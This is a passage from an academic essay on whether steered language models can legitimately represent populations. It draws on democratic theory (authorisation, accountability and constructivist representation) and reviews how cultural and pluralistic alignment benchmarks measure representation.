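Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, deny that there is always a definite answer to what the people want. This challenges a defence that might be made of the single model, that it merely reports what the people want and doesn't combine anything. Their example has seven voters and three options. In the invented country, the options might be that children pay for their parents' care, that children and the state share the cost, or that taxes pay for everything.

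| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Children pay | Shared cost | Taxes pay |
| 2 | Shared cost | Taxes pay | Children pay |
| 1 | Taxes pay | Shared cost | Children pay |

If only first choices count, "children pay" wins with four votes out of seven. Another common method, the Borda count, gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. "Shared cost" then wins with 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 points, against 4 × 2 = 8 for "children pay". The rankings are the same in both cases, and both methods are defensible. If a model is used to report what these seven people want, its output has to favour one result, whether or not its developers thought about it.

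Revel and Pénigaud therefore want people to use AI summaries of public opinion like a compass, to suggest directions without prescribing a route. They give several reasons why these summaries should not settle binding decisions. The first is interpretability. Legitimate power depends on informed consent, so everyone must be able to see the rules by which people gain power. Voters understand "one person, one vote", but nobody can follow how a language model weighs one person's paragraph against another's.

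They also argue that citizens should share control of the state equally. People cannot verify that a model gave everyone's words the same weight, and they cannot hold it to account afterwards. If they ask for its reasons, it will generate plausible ones that may have little to do with how it arrived at the answer. It also has no stable commitments that people could hold it to. If people come to regard a model as wiser than they are, they may feel unqualified to overrule it, in which case their authorisation is no longer conditional.

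The argument from interpretability works well against replacing a vote with a model, but it is less convincing when people vote on whether to appoint the model. Voters don't know how a minister's mind works either, but they know how she got the job and how she could lose it. An organisation such as the developer or a ministry could also answer for the model. Revel and Pénigaud cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that companies, churches and unions can be agents coherent enough for others to know what to expect of them.

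Blind deference is a harder problem because it affects the people who have the power to dismiss the model. If the model is usually right, they may never dare to use that power.

### Representatives who need little supervision

Mansbridge's work supports a different reply, which is that good representatives often do not need the threat of dismissal. In *Rethinking Representation*, Mansbridge (2003) distinguishes four forms of representation. Voters can punish promissory representatives for breaking campaign promises. Anticipatory representatives do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. Gyroscopic representatives follow their own convictions, and surrogate representatives act for people outside their districts, who cannot vote for them. Mansbridge says that the last three forms do not meet the criteria for democratic accountability that theorists developed for promissory representation,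 but that each has its own standards.

Mansbridge's defence of gyroscopic representation relies on what she calls the selection model. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, sets two conditions for this model. The representative must already want to do roughly what the voters want, for reasons that don't depend on the voters' threats. The voters must also have good information about those reasons, or about past behaviour that reveals them. Voters can then choose well and leave the representative largely alone. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, adds that this is efficient when representatives are hard to monitor and face decisions that nobody can foresee.

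In one way, a steered model suits this approach better than a politician does. Officials could ask it about thousands of imaginary laws before appointing it, whereas voters have to judge a candidate by a record and a few speeches. But the results are evidence only about the version they tested. Politicians change their minds too, but no company can change a politician's dispositions overnight. If the developer can do that to the model, people can no longer use its past behaviour to predict what it will do, and the second condition fails.

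The developer could give an independent body a copy of the model and its standing instructions, and promise to run only that version. That would restore the second condition, but the model could not keep up when opinion or the law changed. People could instead select the developer and trust it to update the model well. The two conditions would then apply to a company, which also wants to make money and may keep its reasons for a change private.

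Mansbridge's argument is also compatible with much of the case for authorisation. Voters elect her gyroscopic representatives, and she insists that voters must be able to remove them fairly easily. She rejects constant supervision, partly because it can reduce people's motivation. In one experiment she cites, people who had been paid to solve puzzles later did fewer of them without pay than people who had never been paid. This concern gives a ministry no obvious reason to avoid testing a model every day, since testing costs little and won't have that effect on the model.

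Surrogate representation seems closer to the case of a model that nobody appointed, since the people represented can neither choose nor dismiss their representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that surrogate representatives sometimes feel responsible to these people anyway, and a developer might too. But a surrogate legislator still has voters of her own who elected her and can remove her, while an unappointed model has none. Surrogates can also drop a cause without warning, and the outsiders who relied on them can do nothing about it, so this kind of representation is insecure even when a human provides it.

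### Seven ways to hold a developer to account

Voters are not the only people who can impose sanctions. Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms that constrain powerful organisations in world politics, where there is no global electorate. Applied to the company that built the invented country's model, they would work roughly like this:

| Mechanism | Who can use it | What they could do to the developer | What the ten million control |
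|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers | Discipline staff who change the model without permission | Nothing |
| Supervisory | The state or a regulator | Inspect the company or restrict what it may do | Something, through elections |
| Fiscal | Whoever funds the work | Withhold payment | Something, through elections |
| Legal | Courts | Enforce a ban on changes that nobody approved | Something, if citizens can sue |
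| Market | Investors and customers | Take their money elsewhere | Little, if the ministry is the only customer |
| Peer | Other developers and research groups | Criticise the company's tests or stop cooperating | Nothing |
| Public reputation | The press and the public | Damage the company's name | Something, if they notice the change |

Several mechanisms could constrain a developer, but the population controls most of them only indirectly or not at all. It would have even less control over a foreign company. Grant and Keohane observe that firms answer to the law and regulators of the states that charter them, but that globally only markets and reputation constrain them. Shareholders can't be relied on to protect the population, because they are unlikely to object to conduct that benefits the company at outsiders' expense.

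Sanctions also require somebody to notice that something has gone wrong, and the public can punish the wrong party when nobody independent has checked the facts. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that a Shell installation in the North Sea held 5,000 tons of oil, and the campaign badly damaged the company's reputation. Greenpeace later admitted it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures.

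If a model can change overnight, an outside body would have to ask it the same questions regularly and publish any changes in its answers. Even then, the ministry might have acted on the new answers for days before anyone objected. Accountability after the fact therefore also needs a check, such as a rule that someone outside the company must approve each update before it takes effect. The penalty also has to fall on people who would mind it, such as the company's owners or the responsible minister, because the model loses nothing when a contract is cancelled.

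### What public-input exercises gave participants

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the rules with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. This list shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a model on each list, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests and was about equally capable. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

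The participants therefore influenced a product that many people used. But the organisers decided which proposals to exclude and how to word the principles, and Anthropic decided what to carry over into its released models. The participants could not have made Anthropic adopt a second principle, or restore the first if it later removed it.

A project by Konya and colleagues, which Lazar and Manuali describe, gave participants a vote at the end as well. Participants ranked one another's statements, and a language model drafted policies based on those that caused the least disagreement. The organisers chose some of the drafts, and experts they had picked refined them. Participants commented on the refined policies, then voted on each one and on the whole set. This is closer to authorisation, because participants could reject a finished text. But the organisers still controlled which texts reached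 the vote, and no developer had to adopt the resulting policies.

OpenAI's exercises concern its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements justified a change.

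OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that such mechanisms help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. A survey can improve a company's decisions, but the public would have control only if it could make the company do something the company did not want to do. Broad agreement with the document is not authorisation either, because people can agree with rules without having had any say in who makes them. Young's objection to randomly drawn panels also applies here, since nothing connects the thousand respondents to the billions of people outside the survey.

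All these exercises were about how a chatbot should behave, and Lazar and Manuali think authorisation matters much less for a chatbot's conversational norms than for the coercive power of the state. Consulting 1,000 people about a product is more than most companies do, but it would be far too little for a model that spoke for a country in negotiations or drafted its laws.

### What would count as appointing a model

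To authorise a model to draft the support law, the ten million would need to know which version they were approving, what standing instructions it had, and for what task and period. Approving "the national AI" would not be enough, because the name could refer to a different model next month. They would also need a real chance to refuse, such as a parliamentary vote after a public debate, or a referendum offering a choice between this model, another one and none. If the model were to speak for an Indigenous people within the country, the decision would belong to that people's own institutions, because a vote of the whole country would come from the wrong population.

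The approval would have to lapse if a change to the model shifted its answers by more than an agreed amount, and the developer would then need a new vote. Security repairs that stayed within that limit might not need one. An independent body could keep a copy of the approved version and ask it and the current model the same questions. It should keep some of those questions secret so that the developer could not train the model to pass.

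Someone would also have to explain what the model did. Mansbridge proposes that a petition with enough signatures should either force the officials behind an unpopular policy to answer questions at a public hearing or trigger an assembly of randomly selected citizens. Either could work for a model, with the minister and the developer's managers attending. Revel and Pénigaud warn that only about 8% to 13% of people typically accept an invitation to such an assembly, and that its organisers choose the experts and frame the questions. Because organisers have that influence, neither the ministry nor the developer should organise it.

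The population must be able to revoke the authorisation without the consent of the ministry or the developer, and revoking it must be practical. If the ministry has let go of everyone who used to draft laws, switching the model off may leave nobody to do the work, and citizens will hesitate to demand it. The country would have to keep some of those people, and it could make the authorisation expire on a set date unless voters or parliament renew it. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, copies would keep running after the authorisation was revoked. The population could still withdraw the model's official standing, and anyone who then claimed that a copy spoke for the population would be doing so without the country's permission.

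## Models treated as spokespeople, and their effect on those they speak for

People may accept a claim to speak for a group even when nobody in the group gave permission. If a company tells an official that its model speaks for a minority, and the official begins to quote the model, the minority gains a spokesperson it did not choose. Constructivist political theorists think representation generally arises this way, as some people make claims to represent others and those claims are accepted or rejected. They also think this process changes the people represented, because the way others portray them partly shapes their interests and identity.

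### A developer's claim to a ministry

In the invented country, a language minority of 400,000 people comes from the mountains. A developer has steered a model towards their values and presents it to the ministry drafting the support law. In Saward's scheme, the developer is the maker of the claim, the model is its subject and the ministry is the audience. The object is the minority as the developer pictures it, perhaps as a close-knit people who nurse their parents at home. The referent is the actual 400,000 people, many of whom moved to the capital years ago.

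For Saward, representation is something people do, and it lasts only as long as they keep making and accepting such claims. The developer's presentation achieves nothing unless somebody accepts it. Fossen gives the example of a party for the elderly that wins no votes and fails to represent old people because they evidently don't recognise themselves in its description of them. The party's audience includes the people it describes, but the ministry's officials may never have met anyone from the mountains, and they can accept the developer's claim without the minority hearing about it.

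Fossen thinks Saward's scheme lumps together things that people can dispute separately. Suppose the developer says, "Our model speaks for the mountain people, who nurse their parents at home, and it advises you to drop the clause on nursing homes." The developer is presenting the model as a spokesperson, describing the minority and arguing for a policy. A village mayor might reply that nobody asked the model to speak for the mountain people, that a third of the village's old people live in nursing homes, or that the clause should stay. Good survey results would address only the objection to the description, and only if the survey had asked about nursing homes.

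People can also reject a description in two ways, which Fossen sums up as "I'm not one of you" and "that's not who we are". A student in the capital whose grandparents left the mountains might say the first, and the mayor the second. Better data could satisfy the mayor but not the student, who objects to the developer counting her as part of the group at all.

Saward has also written about "shape-shifting" representatives, who present themselves differently to different audiences. Fossen points out that people who represent nobody do this too. The developer could tell the ministry's statisticians that the model is a forecasting tool and tell the minority's newspaper that it is the people's own voice. The model's account of the minority can also change with the prompt. A journalist can compare two of a politician's speeches, but the ministry and the newspaper would each see only their own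 conversations with the model.

### How an audience creates a spokesperson

Audience conferral does not require anyone to make a claim like the developer's. Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, lists four ways in which an audience can confer the role of informal, unelected representative. In the ministry, they might look like this:

| Way of conferring the role | What the audience does | Example in the ministry |
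|---|---|---|
| Ascription | Treats someone's statements as though the group had made them | An analyst pastes the model's answer into a briefing under "What the minority thinks" |
| Credibility conferral | Treats someone as a credible source on the group's values, interests or preferences | Her director trusts the briefing because the model did well in a survey test |
| Testimonial reliance | Relies on someone's testimony to understand what the group's members want | The drafting team reads the answers to find out why the minority dislikes nursing homes |
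| Invitation | Asks someone to stand in for the group when its interests are at stake | The ministry gives the model the minority's place in a consultation |

These are ordinary things to do, and the analyst can do them without thinking of the model as a representative. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, adds that the more of these signs there are, the more confident one can be that an audience has conferred the role. The role applies only to that audience in that context, so the analyst can make the model a spokesperson in her own ministry while the health ministry continues to consult the minority's council. But within her ministry the model now has what Salkin calls the power to influence, the capacity to shape what an audience believes about the group.

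Even a person's opponents can help make him a spokesperson. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, recounts how Booker T. Washington addressed an exposition in Atlanta in 1895 and promised white Southerners the "patient, sympathetic help of my race". Nobody had elected him, but Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, had introduced him as a representative of Black Americans, and two presidents later sought his advice. W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his most persistent critics, also called him the one recognised spokesman of his people. A newspaper that attacked a model's opinions while reporting them as those of a minority group would similarly strengthen the model's standing as the group's spokesperson.

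An audience can be badly mistaken about the person it chooses as a spokesperson. Salkin imagines Ambor, a Black student who grew up in Jamaica and recently moved to the United States. When a seminar turns to growing up Black in America, her 14 white classmates all look to her, although they know where she comes from. They have no good reason to treat her as an authority, but what she says will still affect what they believe about Black Americans. On this account, a model with a poor survey score would still represent the minority inside the ministry, though the officials' trust in it would be less reasonable.

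Treating someone as a representative makes them one only if the audience is sincere. In January 1956, during the Montgomery bus boycott, the city's mayor met three little-known Black ministers from outside Martin Luther King's organisation and announced that they had agreed to a settlement. He had already dealt with King as the community's spokesman. Salkin concludes that he only pretended to take the three men for representatives, so that others would believe it and he could avoid further negotiations with King. A government that was tired of bargaining with the minority's council could likewise pretend that a model spoke for the minority, as long as the newspapers believed it.

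Some representatives don't know they have the role, and others know but don't want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them unwitting and unwilling representatives, and Salkin describes both as conscripted. The company behind a general-purpose model could be in either position. It may not know that a ministry is asking its model about the mountain people, or it may have told the ministry to stop.

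Nor does an audience give a model any authority by treating it as a spokesperson, because the group itself has not authorised it. According to Salkin, authorised spokespeople have more discretion than unauthorised ones and, unlike them, can make concessions on the group's behalf. If the model writes that the minority would accept fewer nursing homes in return for cash payments, the minority has conceded nothing, but officials may wrongly draft the law as if it had.

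### Simulated respondents

Researchers already build models, such as the Brazilian digital twins, that can take the place of people an analyst would otherwise survey. A market research firm could question a thousand simulated members of the mountain minority and present the results in the same kind of table it uses for real people's answers.

One could object that relying on a simulation doesn't make it a representative, just as relying on a census doesn't make the census one. If every credible source about a group were its representative, encyclopedias would represent nearly everyone, and the concept would be useless. Salkin's account avoids part of this problem because it allows only individuals and groups to be representatives, which rules out a census. It may also rule out the model, in which case the developer, as a group of people, would be the representative and would speak through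 the model.

A person who only reports on a group can end up speaking for it. Salkin gives the example of a scholar who spends years studying how tornado damage has affected people in one neighbourhood. As the work becomes well known, people invite the scholar to speak about the neighbourhood, and in time they treat the scholar as speaking for its residents. Simulated respondents make this shift easier because their output reads like testimony. A table might show that 62% of the minority oppose the clause on nursing homes, whereas an interview with a simulated grandmother might include the sentence "we don't send our parents away". A minister who quotes that sentence in parliament attributes to the minority something that none of its members said.

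The analyst could avoid this by changing the heading in her briefing from "What the minority thinks" to "What the model predicted". Her colleagues would still be relying on the model, but they would know they were reading a prediction and might look for statements from members of the minority.

### Whether the analyst may use the model this way

Salkin proposes that before an audience treats someone as speaking for a group, it must conclude that it is reasonable to believe the speaker has the knowledge the context requires, is willing to speak for the group, and has or would have the group's authorisation. The audience must also conclude that there is no presumption against giving the speaker this role, or that any such presumption has been rebutted. Salkin developed this test for human and organisational spokespeople, so applying it to a language model extends her account.

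A model may predict the minority's answers about family duty well and still predict poorly how they would feel about a nursing home two hours away by bus. The analyst would need evidence that the model is reliable for this group on this kind of question, which an overall score can't provide.

It is hard to say what willingness would mean for a model. The analyst could ask whether it agrees to speak for the minority, but a small change in the prompt might turn a yes into a no, so neither answer would tell her much. Salkin says that conscripted people can often reasonably refuse the duties of a spokesperson, for instance when the audience's reasons for choosing them are demeaning or the duties would be too great a burden. If a model has nothing to lose by taking on the role, this reason for requiring its consent disappears. The reason still applies to the company, which can be willing or unwilling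 in the ordinary sense and would have to deal with the minority's complaints. If the company states in its terms of use that nobody should treat the model's answers as the voice of a group, the analyst can conclude that it is unwilling.

The words "would have" allow for authorisation that was never actually given, because the minority may never have considered the matter. But the analyst can't find out whether the minority would approve by asking the model, since she would already have to trust the model to believe its answer. She would have to ask the minority's council, and she could ask the council about nursing homes in the same conversation.

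Salkin describes a strong presumption that bears on the last condition. If a group's oppressors justified its oppression by saying that it could not govern itself, outsiders should not speak for the group without deferring to it. An outsider can overcome this presumption only if the group has authorised them and they are actively in conversation with its members. Suppose earlier governments ran the mountain people's affairs and justified this by saying that the people were too backward to run them. A model that a company in the capital trained on a five-year-old survey would not overcome the presumption, because it is not in conversation with the mountain people.

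The analyst would therefore probably fail the test. Salkin herself says its conditions are hard to meet, and many human spokespeople would not meet them either. Failing would not remove the model's influence, because the test is about what audiences ought to do.

Using a model may also have advantages. Without one, the analyst might turn to the one colleague in her office whose family comes from the mountains. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin says that audiences often keep treating people in this position as spokespeople even after they object, and that it is up to the audience to stop. A model could spare the colleague that role. Salkin also thinks an outsider may sometimes be the better spokesperson. Undocumented Americans, for example, risk deportation if they speak publicly about their situation.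 A model might convey their concerns without exposing any of them, provided nobody could identify them from its training data.

However, Ambor can tell her classmates that she grew up in Jamaica, and the colleague can say that he left the mountains when he was six. A model may answer just as fluently when it has little evidence. The mountain people also can't correct answers they never see. Salkin holds that informal representatives of oppressed and marginalised groups must consult them, be transparent with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. For a model, the developer or the ministry would have to do this. They could start by publishing the analyst's questions and the model's answers and asking the minority to respond.

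### Portraits that change the people in them

So far the model has affected only what officials believe. Fossen explains how a portrayal can also change the person it portrays. A self-conscious king sees a painting of himself as a majestic figure, gains confidence and changes his posture, and so becomes majestic, which makes the once inaccurate painting accurate. This works only because the king sees the painting and responds to it. A model can change the mountain people in this way if they use it themselves, but not if officials consult it in private. The laws that result from those private consultations may still change the people's lives.

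Fossen distinguishes acting for people from portraying them. A model could portray a community to thousands of its own members every day even if, as its developer may insist, it has no mandate, casts no votes and acts for nobody.

Constructivists expect such portrayals to have an effect because they doubt that people form political opinions alone. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) starts from a conflict between political scientists' expectation that democratic governments respond to what people want and their finding that what people want depends on the context. Disch returns to how opinions form in a Czech interview, *Reprezentace je narativ, nikoliv fakt* ("Representation is a narrative, not a fact"; Disch, Broučková and Bíba, 2025). She says people take cues from a party or from public figures they respect, much as they copy others in the rest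 of life, and she does not regard this as cheating. She concludes that representation starts from the topics and priorities that politicians set and influential figures help to shape, because voters don't have a finished set of preferences beforehand.

A steered model could easily become one of these sources. A woman from the mountains who has never thought about nursing homes might ask it what people there think of the new law. If it answers that they look after their own, she comes away with a belief about her neighbours, which may be false, and perhaps also with an idea of what a good daughter is supposed to think. She might then ask it to help her write to her member of parliament. If ten thousand people accept similar drafts, parliament will receive the same argument ten thousand times, and the letters may all leave out the concerns those people had, such as the cost, the distance or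 a bad experience with a particular home.

The influence may also be welcome. Salkin notes that informal representatives can help people see that they belong to a group and share political interests. Families who left the mountains for different parts of the capital might learn from the model that they all want schools in their language.

To measure this model's effect, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to three groups. One would discuss the support law with the model, another would read an accurate table of the survey results, and the third would do neither. The table group is necessary because people can have good reasons to change their minds when they learn what others think. If support rose by eight percentage points among those who used the model and by seven among those who read the table, information could explain most of the change. If it rose by eight points with the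 model but only one with the table, something else about the model would be responsible. The researchers should ask again two months later, since many changes of opinion fade. They could also have everyone write a letter about the law and count how many different reasons each group gave.

With support at about 70%, reliably detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes roughly 1,300 people in each. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a small study, but in a country of ten million it would amount to half a million people.

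### Surveys that record the model's influence

If the model does change opinions, surveys will start to pick up its influence, and this complicates any later check of its accuracy. Let $s_t$ be the percentage of people who support the law in year $t$, and let $m_t$ be the percentage that the model reports. Suppose that each year public opinion moves a fraction $k$ of the way towards the model's figure:

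$$s_{t+1} = s_t + k\,(m_t - s_t)$$

In this invented example, real support starts at 70%, the model reports 85%, and $k$ is 0.1. Real opinion would also change for other reasons. After one year support is 71.5%, and after ten years it is about 80%. The model's error has shrunk from 15 percentage points to about 5, although nobody has improved the model. An evaluator who compared the model with the latest survey would report that it had become more accurate.

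Retraining the model on each new survey seems like the obvious solution, because it keeps the model in touch with what people think now. But suppose that the model always understates the opposition by half, whatever data it gets, because its answers are too concentrated on the most common view. Opposition then falls by 5% of its current level each year:

| | Model that always reports 85% | Model retrained every year |
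|---|---|---|
| Real support at the start | 70% | 70% |
| After 10 years | 80% | 82% |
| After 20 years | 83% | 89% |
| In the long run | 85% | 100% |

The model that nobody updates pulls opinion towards a fixed point, while the one retrained on new surveys follows opinion and keeps pulling it further, until almost no opposition remains. Each new survey would accurately record what people said that year, and the developer could truthfully say that it had trained the model on the people's own answers.

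A survey from before the model's release would help, but opinion might have changed over ten years even without the model. A better method would be to release the model in some randomly chosen districts a year or two before the others and compare the two groups. Asking people whether they use the model is a weaker method, because those who already agree with it may use it more.

Disch makes a similar point about surveys of American voters. She thinks that their division into two hostile camps largely reflects the choices the parties offer, whereas many observers think that voters sorted themselves and politicians merely reflect this. She compares voters to people in a city with poor public transport. Most of them drive, but this is better evidence about the buses than about how much they like cars. Similarly, a survey that finds 70% support for the law may partly record which options people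 have heard about, and a model trained on it will probably offer them the same options again.

### Judging a representative that shapes opinion

If representatives help form the opinions they represent, those opinions can't serve as an independent test of how well they are represented. Critics conclude that constructivists cannot tell good representation from bad. Ballacci, in *Constructivist Representation and Democracy*, writes of a "normative deadlock", and Disch herself asked in the title of a 2015 article whether constructivism was a normative dead end. The objection is practical for steered models, because a developer whose model misrepresents a population could wait until the population agrees with the model.

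Saward's *Making Representations* argues that a representative claim can gain democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. *Representation in the audience democracy*, by Schulte, explains that this constituency includes the people the claim's maker means to speak for and anyone else who recognises themselves in the claim. The conditions are those of an open society, including freedom to criticise and alternative sources of information. Disch objects that this gives theorists the last word, which Saward wanted the people to have. If people accept a claim but a theorist judges that their society is not open enough, their acceptance does not count.

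She has found a real inconsistency, but the conditions are worth keeping for a steered model. If the mountain people learn about the support law mostly from the model, a poll showing that they accept the model as their voice is weak evidence of anything except the model's influence.

Disch proposes judging a whole system of representation by its reflexivity, which Schulte describes as how far the system encourages the people represented to contest what others say and do in their name. Schulte objects that this standard does not tell an individual representative what to do. That gap is serious for a politician but matters less for a model, whose conduct depends on the people who build and use it. To apply the standard to the ministry's arrangement, one can check whether the mountain people can see the answers that officials rely on, whether officials have to reply to their objections, and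 whether the council still gets a hearing. An arrangement could fail all three tests even if the model's survey scores were excellent.

Disch is also less worried about manipulation than her critics are. She says in the interview that people overestimate the power of those who spread disinformation, because messages compete and people interpret them according to their own priorities and party loyalties, so a message doesn't always have the effect its author intended. She does count faked recordings of politicians as manipulation. Her reply is persuasive where opponents can hear a claim and answer it, but less so for a model that talks to each citizen in private, because the council can't contradict an answer it never heard. The developer could reduce this problem by letting the council ask the model any question and publish the replies.

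She also suggests a standard that doesn't depend on what people already want. At its best, she says, representation helps people understand what is happening around them and choose between real possibilities. A model that told citizens the support law would pay for everyone's care at no cost to anyone would fail this standard, however many people came to agree with it.

Fossen thinks constructivists can also keep Pitkin's requirement that representatives be responsive to the represented. Disch takes Pitkin to mean that the people may influence their representative but not the other way around, which would rule out nearly every politician. Fossen reads Pitkin as concerned with justification. Representatives may try to change people's minds, but they have to justify what they do in terms of those people's interests, and the people owe them no justification in return. A developer whose model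 had raised support for the law from 70% to 80% could not cite the 80% as a justification, and would have to explain what the law does for the million people who changed their minds.

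## What current evaluations take representation to be

A developer who has to justify a steered model to the public will usually point to a test score. What the developer can justify with that score depends on what the researchers compared and what they counted as success. Both choices rest on a view of what it means to represent people, though researchers seldom state it. For example, a model could score very well on knowledge of a country's festivals and still misreport what people there think of the support law.

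### Positions on a map of values

Political scientists use the Inglehart–Welzel map to place countries by their average answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival, or concern with physical and economic security, to self-expression, which includes tolerance and gender equality. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put the ten questions to five OpenAI models and placed the models on the map beside 107 countries and territories. They treated a model as better aligned with a country the closer the two were on the map.

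When the prompt named no country, the models came closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Naming each country in the prompt reduced its average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71% of countries. Its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36 when it was told to answer as someone born and living there, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43 when it was told to answer as someone from Finland. If resemblance is enough for representation, GPT-4o represented Finns better when the prompt named no country than when it was asked to answer as one of them. Anyone who finds this odd probably thinks a representative should resemble people because of something it has learned about them, not by accident.

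*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the method with models that anyone can download. These models also lean towards some cultures by default. Naming the country in the prompt reduces the distance between the model and that country for many countries, and software that searches for better prompts reduces it further in several tests. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models scenarios instead of survey questions, but converts their answers to the survey's scales and places the models on the same two axes.

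Because the map uses averages from a single moment, it doesn't show disagreement within a country or change over time. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four recent models with two decades of surveys from 40 countries. Given only a country's name, the models placed it fairly accurately, 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position on a map where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. But among the 36 countries whose values had moved, the survey that best matched a model's placement was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7.0 years older for Claude Opus 4.8.

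The team also named particular years and checked whether the models reproduced the change between them. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced about half of the movement. Six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. This test resembles Achen's measure of responsiveness, applied over time instead of across districts. A delegate who reports what people wanted seven years ago may do well on the map and still mislead a ministry about a subject on which opinion has recently changed.

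### Knowing a culture and sharing its values

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that survey statistics are the wrong target for cultural alignment. They think of a culture as whatever a group regards as its own, which often has nothing to do with the social classes or education levels researchers use to group survey respondents. People in Portugal, for example, love fado, a style of song, whatever their schooling. They also object that the survey approach implies a model can handle at most one culture. This objection is weak, because Tao and colleagues got very different answers from the same model by naming different countries.

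The main alternative is to test what a model knows about a culture, but Branco and colleagues criticize most of these tests too. BLEnD, a collection of more than 52,000 questions and answers about everyday life in 16 countries, reuses questions by translating them and changing the country, which produced a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China. Other tests rely on encyclopedic facts that are common on the web, so nearly every model does well.

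The Tuguesice-PT test has 327 questions, written by nine students, about things anyone who grew up in Portugal should know, such as who the first king was. The questions don't name the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% right, and 78% when told to assume a Portuguese context. Gervásio 70B, which its developers had fine-tuned for Portuguese, beat the general model it was built from by 40% to 26%. With the same hint, the general model was slightly ahead, by 63% to 61%. The fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's default context more than its knowledge of Portugal. That default still matters, because Portuguese users shouldn't have to specify which country they mean.

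But the test doesn't measure values. Its guidelines admit only factual questions with a single correct answer, and they cite "Who is right in the debate over the legalization of abortion?" as a question to exclude. A foreign diplomat could study for the test and pass it without sharing any Portuguese opinions. Such knowledge helps qualify someone to represent people, as knowing the law helps qualify a lawyer. Branco and colleagues are right that opinion statistics are poor evidence for a claim to know a country's culture. If a government claims that its model represents the people's values, however, the model also has to represent their disagreement about abortion, which may well vary with schooling.

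*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies a method from the study of shared knowledge to survey questions on subjects such as ethics, religion and migration. It treats language models as extra members of a community and scores them by how well they agree with the human consensus. This does measure values, but it treats agreement as competence. In the invented country, both the 30% who oppose the support law and a model that gave their answers would be rated less competent than a model that gave the majority's answers.

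### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which a model can reflect more than one set of values. Later researchers have widely used its definitions.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a model needs two scores. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people support and $O_M$ the set that the model presents, then

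$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Suppose people in the invented country hold four distinct views on who should pay for care, and the model lists five views, three of which are among those four. Its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Without the validity score, a developer could raise coverage by having the model list every view imaginable.

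The OvertonBench benchmark measures coverage using human judgements. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a problem with the benchmark's automated version, in which a second model estimates whether a given user would feel that the whole reply represents her view. A reply that takes her side tends to score higher than one that presents several sides, even though an Overton-pluralistic model is meant to present several. The paper therefore changes the criterion to whether the reply contains at least one view that matches hers. A citizen could feel represented by a reply that speaks as she would, or by one that includes her view among others. A single reply can include the views of both the 70% and the 30%, but it can't take both their sides.

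A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. Adding a country's name to the prompt, as Tao and colleagues did, tests this ability. When the perspective is instead a school of philosophy, such as utilitarianism, the test has little to do with representation because there is no population for the model to misrepresent.

A distributionally pluralistic model matches the population's distribution of responses, which is the ideal behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Sorensen and colleagues found that training models to be helpful and safe can worsen this match. On GlobalOpinionQA questions, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 before that training to 0.55 after it. The researchers consider distributional pluralism suitable for simulating a population, but it makes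 a model's behaviour random, which can be a problem when a developer needs to control it closely. They also note that a model may be unable to satisfy both the Overton and the distributional definitions of pluralism.

### What people's ratings of replies measure

Some researchers ask people to judge a model's replies instead of comparing its answers with a survey. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links 8,011 conversations with language models to surveys of the people who took part. Community Alignment, which Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues released in 2025, collects people's choices between replies in several countries. Both datasets keep individual judgements, so developers can see disagreements that an average would hide. A model does well on such data if it produces the replies people prefer.

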